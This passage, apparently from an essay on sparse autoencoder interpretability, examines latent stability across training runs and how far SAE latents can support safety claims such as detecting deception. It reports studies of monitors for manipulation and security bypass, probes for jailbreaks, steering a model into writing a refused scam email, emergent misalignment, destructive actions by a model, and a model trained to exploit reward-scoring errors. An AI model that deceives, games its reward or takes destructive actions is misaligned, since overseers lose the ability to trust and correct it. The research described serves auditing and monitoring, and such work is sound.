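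Human labels provide better evidence. For each latent, Jacquier and colleagues found the most common ImageNet class among the images that activated it and calculated that class's share. With $k = 32$, the average share rose from 24% to 38% for one model and from 22% to 28% for another. This suggests the cleaner latents correspond more closely to categories people recognize. But it isn't evidence that the network represents each category separately, because a latent could match a class by combining several of the network's features.

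The penalties also left the total class information in the code unchanged. When a classifier could use enough latents, its accuracy was about 82% with either penalty or with none. The monosemanticity scores and class labels don't measure whether known features were recovered, and the experiments did not include untrained image models. The gains may therefore reflect better recovery, more selective trimming, or both.

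Changing $k$ affected monosemanticity even without the new penalties. For one image model on ImageNet, the average score rose from 0.155 at $k = 128$ to 0.239 at 64 and 0.346 at 32. The image model was the same in all three cases, so its latents appeared cleaner because competition was stricter. On SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, Korznikov and colleagues found that looser competition improved recovery. Raising $k$ from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between true features and their closest atoms from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK. The two datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but these results suggest that stricter competition could make latents appear cleaner while recovering the true features less well.

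### The missing experiment

A better test would measure both on the same data while changing only the competition rule. Existing comparisons on artificial data do part of this, but the data usually contain separate features for the SAE to find. Such comparisons can show that a method missed or mixed real features, but not how many clean latents it would produce if the data had no such features.

The experiment would need at least three kinds of artificial data:

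- sparse sums of separate features;
- quantities that vary continuously;
- Gaussian noise with the same means and covariances as the other two.

The SAEs would have the same number of latents, starting weights, training data and average L0. They would differ only in their competition rule, which could be ReLU with a penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK or the locally competitive algorithm. Repeating the comparison at several values of L0 would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of sparsity.

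Every data point, even in the noise, would also need an accurate description of its position. A describer could then recognize an arbitrary sector if a latent consistently responded to it, which would avoid the weakness of the control used by Heap and colleagues. The experimenters would score how clean each latent appeared and, separately, how well it matched a ground-truth feature.

If a stricter rule improved both scores on the separate features but made little difference on the noise, competition would be helping to find features. If latents became equally clean on all three kinds of data, their cleanness would not be evidence of separate features. An intermediate result is more likely, because the plane example shows that top-1 can divide noise into clean sectors. Each rule's score on noise would then be its baseline, and only cleanness above that baseline would be evidence of real features.

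The same comparison would be useful on language models. Heap and colleagues varied $k$ and dictionary size, but didn't compare competition rules on trained and random versions of the same network. If latents from trained networks were better described and less token-specific than latents from random ones under every rule, it would be hard to attribute the difference to competition.

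## Do the same features return when the dictionary is trained again?

A simpler test is to train the same kind of SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. Most runs should find a division that exists in the network, but a boundary created by competition may move between runs, as happened on Rumelhart and Zipser's grid.

Statisticians use the same reasoning to choose the number of clusters in a dataset. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) gives an example in which the data form four clusters at the corners of a square. Two units may separate left from right in one run and top from bottom in the next. Five units have to split one of the clusters, and the one they split can change between runs. With four units, the same clusters come back every time.

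### Matching the latents of two runs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers must match the latents of two runs before comparing them. They usually do this by the cosine similarity of the latents' atoms. One method pairs each atom with the most similar atom in the other run. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that the share of latents that matched was almost the same with either method.

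Most studies count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated atoms rarely come that close. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves the arrangement of its atoms but removes any relation to the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

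But the threshold is too low to detect some important differences. An atom that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a match for either. Similarly, if seven atoms divide the circle of the week into days and a second run places its atoms half a day later, each atom has a similarity of 0.90 with its nearest counterpart. All seven latents then seem to return, although every boundary has moved from midnight to noon.

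Comparing activations as well as atoms would reveal that shift. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two comparisons can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly. Two latents can have identical atoms and never be active together, or have perpendicular atoms and always be active together.

In practice the comparisons usually agree. For SAEs on Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing one matched latent has the same effect on the network's output as removing the other.

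### How many latents return?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its atom both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

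Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a latent for characters inside longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10.

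Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They averaged the similarity of all matched atoms, without a threshold, and got about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because an average can be high even if many latents fail a strict rule. Their SAEs also had half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more. In addition, the SAEs were trained on a different part of the network and used the settings that gave the most consistent results.

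Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across training runs than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency. Rarely active latents were also less consistent in TopK SAEs, where the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

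Return rates also depend heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Lim and colleagues used 8,192 latents and a $k$ of 64 on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and found that 64% of latents had a match in both of two other runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used 16,384 latents on the same layer, and fewer than 10% had a match. When they added a small penalty on large weights, roughly 90% of the latents died, but about half of the live ones had a match. They suspect that the penalty helped mainly by shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size. Because return rates vary this much on one layer, a low rate alone can't show that the network lacks distinct features.

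### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

It is hard to tell from only two or three runs whether a latent returns half the time or nearly always. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had an atom whose similarity to it was at least 0.7.

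The average latent returned in about 75% of runs. About half of the latents were stable, returning in at least 95% of runs, and another 8% to 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The rest fell in between, with relatively few near the middle.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still changed the explained variance and the language model's predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so they could hide an unstable latent that matters a lot in a few unusual cases.

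The descriptions of the two groups also differed. Unstable latents mostly tracked the surface form of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often tracked phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5, given only the descriptions, correctly identified a latent's group 88% of the time.

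The sparsity rule affected how many latents were unstable:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52% |

TopK and BatchTopK had almost three times as many unstable latents as JumpReLU, with only slightly better reconstruction. Ranking latents against one another may therefore make the result depend more on the random start. But making the ranking stricter, by lowering $k$ from 80 to 32, cut the share of unstable latents from 12% to 5%, though it also lowered explained variance somewhat. The stricter dictionary isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may mix features the same way each time.

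### The subspace that did return

Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the unstable latents did not return individually, together they covered a similar part of the activation space in every run. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run described those in another run nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. Some overlap would occur by chance, because this part of the space has an effective size of about 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked about as well on other runs.

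One explanation is that the same subspace can be described in several valid ways. For example, any position on a map can be given by distances north and east, or by distances along two other axes. If nothing in the data favours one set of axes, different runs may learn different ones.

The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread through the whole space, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. Across runs, the SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out features almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane returned only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly. However, the subspace they covered was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

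Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many combinations of atoms can produce the same point, and these data violate a condition of Hillar and Sommer's guarantee.

But a different choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the low return rate. If a run had four atoms spaced evenly around the plane, every direction in it would lie within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to count as a match. So the learned atoms must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane. In a subspace of hundreds of dimensions, different axes can easily be almost perpendicular, so the explanation is more plausible for GPT-2 than for the artificial data meant to illustrate it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation may not account for every unstable latent.

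### Does more data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activation vectors. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose steadily:

| Activation vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU |
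|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well even if their latents are largely different. Even with 5 million vectors, matching by encoder weights and matching by atoms gave the same counterpart for 67% of BatchTopK latents, although few of these pairs were similar enough to pass the similarity threshold. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that recognisable counterparts emerge before the latents closely agree.

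Some of this agreement may arise because the SAEs probably began from the same weights and some latents stayed close to their starting points. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had separate random starts. The experiment shows that the amount of data matters, but it probably overstates how many latents would return from a new random start.

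More data doesn't remove the dependence on the seed either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Real features that fail to return

Song and colleagues show that training runs can learn different latents even when they find the true features. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. They explain that several latents can match the same feature about equally well, so different runs end up with different sets. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the first average covers only 80 latents and the second covers all 160, including any that match nothing well.

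The 20 features in the plane were also real, and the data still contained information about them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAE's atoms were. This method relied on knowing how many features to look for, so it can't be applied directly to a language model.

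### Artefacts that return

Retraining can also make an artefact look real by reproducing it, as it would with the 6 a.m. boundary in the time-of-day example. According to Von Luxburg, an idealised k-means algorithm that always finds the best solution and has enough data is stable whenever there is a single best solution, even if the number of units is wrong. For example, if two of three clusters are close together, k-means with two units will merge that pair in every run.

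SAEs have the same problem. Absorption lowers the training loss, so a latent for "starts with S, except 'short'" could return in every run with the same settings. So could a latent that mixes features because the SAE's L0 is too low. Changing the dictionary size or L0 would test these latents better than changing the seed.

Real training is less reliable than the idealised algorithm, and this can make retraining more informative. For example, when ordinary k-means has three units for two well-separated clusters, it may split one cluster in about half of the runs and the other in the rest. That disagreement correctly suggests that the third unit has no cluster of its own. Retraining is therefore better at exposing artefacts that depend on where training gets stuck than those that the training objective consistently rewards.

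Tightly packed groups of atoms are hard to judge for this reason. Lim and colleagues found that atoms with many close neighbours returned most often, although they had expected isolated atoms to do so. These matches did not seem accidental, since the matched atoms' activations agreed especially well. The researchers suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that many latents represent in every run. But an SAE also produces crowded atoms when it splits a concept or tiles a continuous range, and it may do so in every run.

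The usual experiments reuse the order of the data as well as the network's activations. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order the same in every run. Lim and colleagues note that the fixed order probably makes latents easier to match, and they did not test whether the same latents would return with a different order.

Null models can help detect artefacts that return when the dictionary is retrained. For clustering, von Luxburg describes comparing the stability of the results with the stability of results on data that has no clusters. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, although many still had high interpretability scores. TopK therefore doesn't produce stable latents from just any activations, which is evidence that the stable latents of the trained network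 depend on something it learned. But the control can't rule out that stable latents are absorbed or mixed, because such latents form only when there are real features to absorb or mix.

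## What follows for claims about safety-relevant features?

A latent that appears in every training run can still be a poor basis for a claim about safety. Suppose researchers find a latent that seems to respond to deception. They might conclude that the network represents deception, that it is deceiving someone whenever the latent is active, that the latent's inactivity is a sign of honesty, or that changing the latent would make the network more honest. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because competition between latents can undermine each in a different way.

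| Claim | What could make it wrong | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A latent for the concept exists | The sparsity rule trimmed its other responses, or it fitted a few examples by chance | It picks out the concept in new texts, at weak as well as strong activations |
| The latent is active, so the behaviour is present | Weak activations often concern something else, and the label may be inaccurate | It distinguishes pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour |
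| The latent is inactive, so the behaviour is absent | Narrower latents took over some cases, the rule removed a weak response, or no latent learned the concept | It detects nearly all of a varied set of known cases |
| Changing the latent changes the behaviour | A large change may disrupt the network, or act through another feature that the atom partly includes | Small changes have the predicted effect, and equal changes along comparable directions do not |

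### Finding a latent for deception

Anthropic researchers made the best-known claims of this kind in 2024, about the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, they found some that responded to security flaws in code, flattery, secrecy, biological weapons and people biding their time before taking revenge. They usually searched by giving the model a few texts on a topic and keeping the latents that were active on all of them but not on unrelated texts.

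Such a filter, like any search through a large dictionary, can let some latents through by chance. Testing the surviving latents on new texts would expose most of these false positives, and Enkhbayar's knockoffs offer a more formal correction. A convincing description isn't enough to rule out chance, since Korznikov and colleagues found that some latents with random encoder weights also scored well for interpretability.

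The researchers illustrated each latent with texts from among the 20 that activated it most strongly. These texts give little evidence about its weaker activations. The researchers were not surprised to find these latents, because the model had learned from text full of betrayals and killer robots. They wrote that many of the latents seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown any to be useful. They also warned that a dictionary might group finer concepts related to dishonesty misleadingly.

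A further problem for claims about a whole dictionary is that the average interpretability score can be high even when the latents responsible for most of the reconstruction are unclear. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an extreme case in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words and a few unclear latents reconstruct everything else. They recommend also calculating an average that gives more weight to latents that are active more often.

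### What an active latent can show

When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, the latents that activated included ones for ghosts, confinement and AI that threatens humanity. The researchers cautioned that this didn't imply malicious goals. For example, a latent for harmful AI might activate when a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

A strongly active latent may also have little effect on the answer. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed each active latent in turn. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activation. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but one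 example is enough to show that a latent's activation and its effect can differ.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about how it tested its models, now include evidence from inside the models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It added that interpretability analyses of the model "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

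An active latent could not by itself establish that a model is aware of a transgression. A latent labelled "transgressive action" might respond to dangerous commands in general, including ones the user had allowed. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same command with and without permission. If the latent were active only without permission, it would be responding to more than danger. Removing its contribution would then show whether that information affected what the model did next.

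Using latents to search for problems is less demanding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes monitoring transcripts from training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, an automated process flagged transcripts in which the relevant activations reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included strategic manipulation, attempts to bypass security, and rule-breaking associated with guilt.

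People can read the flagged transcripts, so a false alarm wastes their time but doesn't have to mislead them. But they can't tell from those transcripts how many problems the process missed.

The same assessment used a language model trained to describe activations in words. According to the summary, the model may make up these descriptions, but Anthropic treated them as solid evidence when they mentioned the same concept at several positions in a text. This model takes the activations directly as input, without an SAE's sparsity constraint. If its descriptions and the latents indicated the same concept, competition between latents would be a less likely explanation for that concept's appearance.

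### What a silent latent can hide

In an invented example, a million texts include 1,000 that contain deception. One latent is active on 850 of these and on no other texts. Because of feature absorption, the other 150 activate narrower latents instead. Anyone who inspects the texts that activate the first latent will find deception every time, so it will look like a perfect feature. But a monitor that relies on it will miss 15% of the deceptive texts.

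The latent's precision, or specificity, is 850/850, or 100%. Its recall, or sensitivity, is 850/1,000, or 85%. Inspecting active examples measures only precision.

Also inspecting some texts on which the latent is inactive would not help much. There are 999,150 such texts, and only about one in 6,700 is deceptive, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 14% chance of including a missed case.

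A better test starts with examples of the concept that were collected without using the latent. If researchers collected 20 deceptive texts this way, there would be a 96% chance that the latent missed at least one. But this assumes that the collection is as varied as the real cases. If all 150 missed texts involved forged invoices and the collection contained none, the latent would pass the test and the monitor would miss every forged invoice.

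Researchers could add the narrower latents to the monitor if they could find them all, though this might reduce its precision. If those latents were also active on 450 honest texts, the larger monitor would detect all 1,000 deceptive texts, but 31% of its alarms would be false.

Some concepts may have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the Anthropic researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The network's activations may still contain a missing concept, and the SAE may even reconstruct it by combining other latents. The absence of an active latent is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't doing something rare and dangerous.

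### Latents against linear probes

Smith and colleagues tested how well latents detect harmful intent in users' requests, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests, some altered to make the task harder. The alterations included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Other alterations turned a harmful text into a harmless request, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

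The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless alterations absent from the training examples. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe on the whole activation vector with classifiers limited to one or a few latents. They expected a few good latents to capture the essential concepts and generalize better to unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers based on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 latents did well on the training examples and on similar new ones, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

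The activations therefore contained the information, but no single latent captured it. Splitting may be part of the reason, since 20 latents did better than one. It can't be the whole reason, because the SAE also discarded some of the information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activations.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the network may not represent harmful intent as one feature. In that case, the probe combined many features and the SAE may have worked as intended. Alternatively, the feature may exist and the SAE may have failed to learn it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

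Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that this was a poor test of SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable parts, a classifier limited to a few of those parts might not handle unfamiliar data better. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal SAE would beat a linear probe. This objection weakens the experiment as evidence about whether latents match the network's features. The latents still fell short as monitors, since they missed information that a simpler method could detect.

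Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels. SAE methods sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods an ensemble could choose from did not consistently improve its results.

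AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covered 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Peng and colleagues report that four other methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did. One was a linear classifier trained on the activations, and another was asking a language model whether the concept was present. Peng and colleagues say this result is to be expected because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activations it was trained to reproduce.

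These baselines need a known concept, and a linear probe also needs labelled examples of it, which seriously limits their use for detecting a kind of deception nobody has yet recognised. But if researchers know what they want to detect and can label enough examples, a latent's clean appearance is a poor reason to prefer it to a probe.

### What an intervention can establish

Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or changing the strength of a latent. When the Anthropic researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for insecure code to five times its highest observed activation, the model wrote a program that allocated one byte too few for a piece of text and never freed the memory. When they set a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email it had previously refused to write.

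These results show that the directions can affect behaviour, but such large changes may push the network into states it never normally reaches. In later experiments, Anthropic found a moderate range of steering strengths that left the model's capabilities intact. Outside that range, capabilities fell significantly. It is therefore more informative to make changes of a normal size, or to remove a latent's contribution where it is naturally active.

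OpenAI researchers reported a stronger example in 2025. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They compared how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with latents that had become more active. Increasing one especially important latent, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, made an ordinary model behave badly, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better.

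The effect is harder to dismiss as general disruption because it occurs in both directions. The researchers also found the latent through a change in the model, so they had more evidence than a description of its strongest examples.

It still doesn't follow that the latent is the unit the network uses. For a small change of size $\alpha$ along an atom $d$, the effect on some measure of the output is approximately

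$$\alpha\,(g \cdot d)$$

where $g$ shows how sensitive that measure is to each coordinate of the activations. Any atom that is not perpendicular to $g$ has some effect. Suppose that the output depends only on a feature $v$, and that the atom is $0.8v + 0.6u$, where $u$ is a perpendicular feature that doesn't affect this output. Steering along the atom has 80% as much effect as steering along $v$, so it would seem to work well even though the atom mixes two features.

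When researchers in the 2024 study asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, the model falsely claimed that it had. Setting a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget it. Increasing a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Because both interventions worked, the success of either one can't show that its latent is the network's own unit for honesty.

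Researchers can narrow down what is responsible for an intervention's effect by removing part of an atom and repeating the intervention, as Chanin and colleagues did with the latent for the word "short". They can also compare the effect of changing the latent with the effects of equally large changes along random directions and related latents. These tests would not prove that a boundary between latents is natural, as the example of the latent for 1920 to 1935 showed.

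Many useful claims don't require a latent to be a natural unit. If reducing activity along a direction makes a model less deceptive across varied tests, and comparable changes along other directions don't, then that direction matters for deception in those tests. This can be true even if the latent also responds to other things or misses some cases of deception.

The label is also a poor guide to what an intervention will do. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotional tone increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative tone reduced them, the opposite of what someone might have predicted from the labels alone.

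The simpler methods of prompting and fine-tuning both did better than steering with SAE latents in AxBench, where a language model judged whether responses were fluent, relevant to the request and related to the chosen concept. However, AxBench used the latent that best predicted when each concept was present, which need not be the one that best produces it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later got much better results from SAEs by selecting latents for their effect on the output, which Peng and colleagues cite as one of several increasingly positive results. The poor performance in AxBench may therefore partly reflect its choice of latents.

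### Latents as a source of hypotheses

Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results mostly concern concepts specified in advance. They think SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how much attention a headline would get, and turned the latents' descriptions into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

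An imperfect latent can still give researchers a useful hypothesis, because they can test the hypothesis without the latent. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract attention, people or a language model can label the headlines for protests directly. The test can then use all the protest headlines, even if the latent missed 15% of them. But the latents would never lead researchers to a concept that has no latent, so a search that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that there is nothing alarming to find.

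The same approach can help explain a model's behaviour. Peng and colleagues describe a model that completed a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme. Further interventions supported this. The conclusion doesn't depend on whether "rabbit" is an indivisible unit in the network.

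Latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the classifiers. Their linear probe also benefited from the cleaned data, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar problems in datasets.

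In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. This is good evidence that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but it doesn't show that they were necessary. Marks, who helped run the study, later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline for the task.

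Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where researchers lack the data to isolate the behaviour they care about. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the listener believes. When the two agree, its answers are the same either way, so labels based on those answers can't teach a probe to tell them apart. A researcher who recognised latents for the listener's beliefs could remove them and see whether the answers changed. Marks cites an earlier experiment that used a similar approach to remove gender information from a classifier of professions, but acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well there, which weakens the experiment as evidence for the approach.

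Because of their results, Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. Marks likewise agreed that SAEs are like clustering algorithms, which can help people make sense of data without revealing its true units.

Anthropic's system cards are broadly consistent with this modest role. The February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents among several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, bases its summary of alignment mainly on behavioural tests and monitoring. It places analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.
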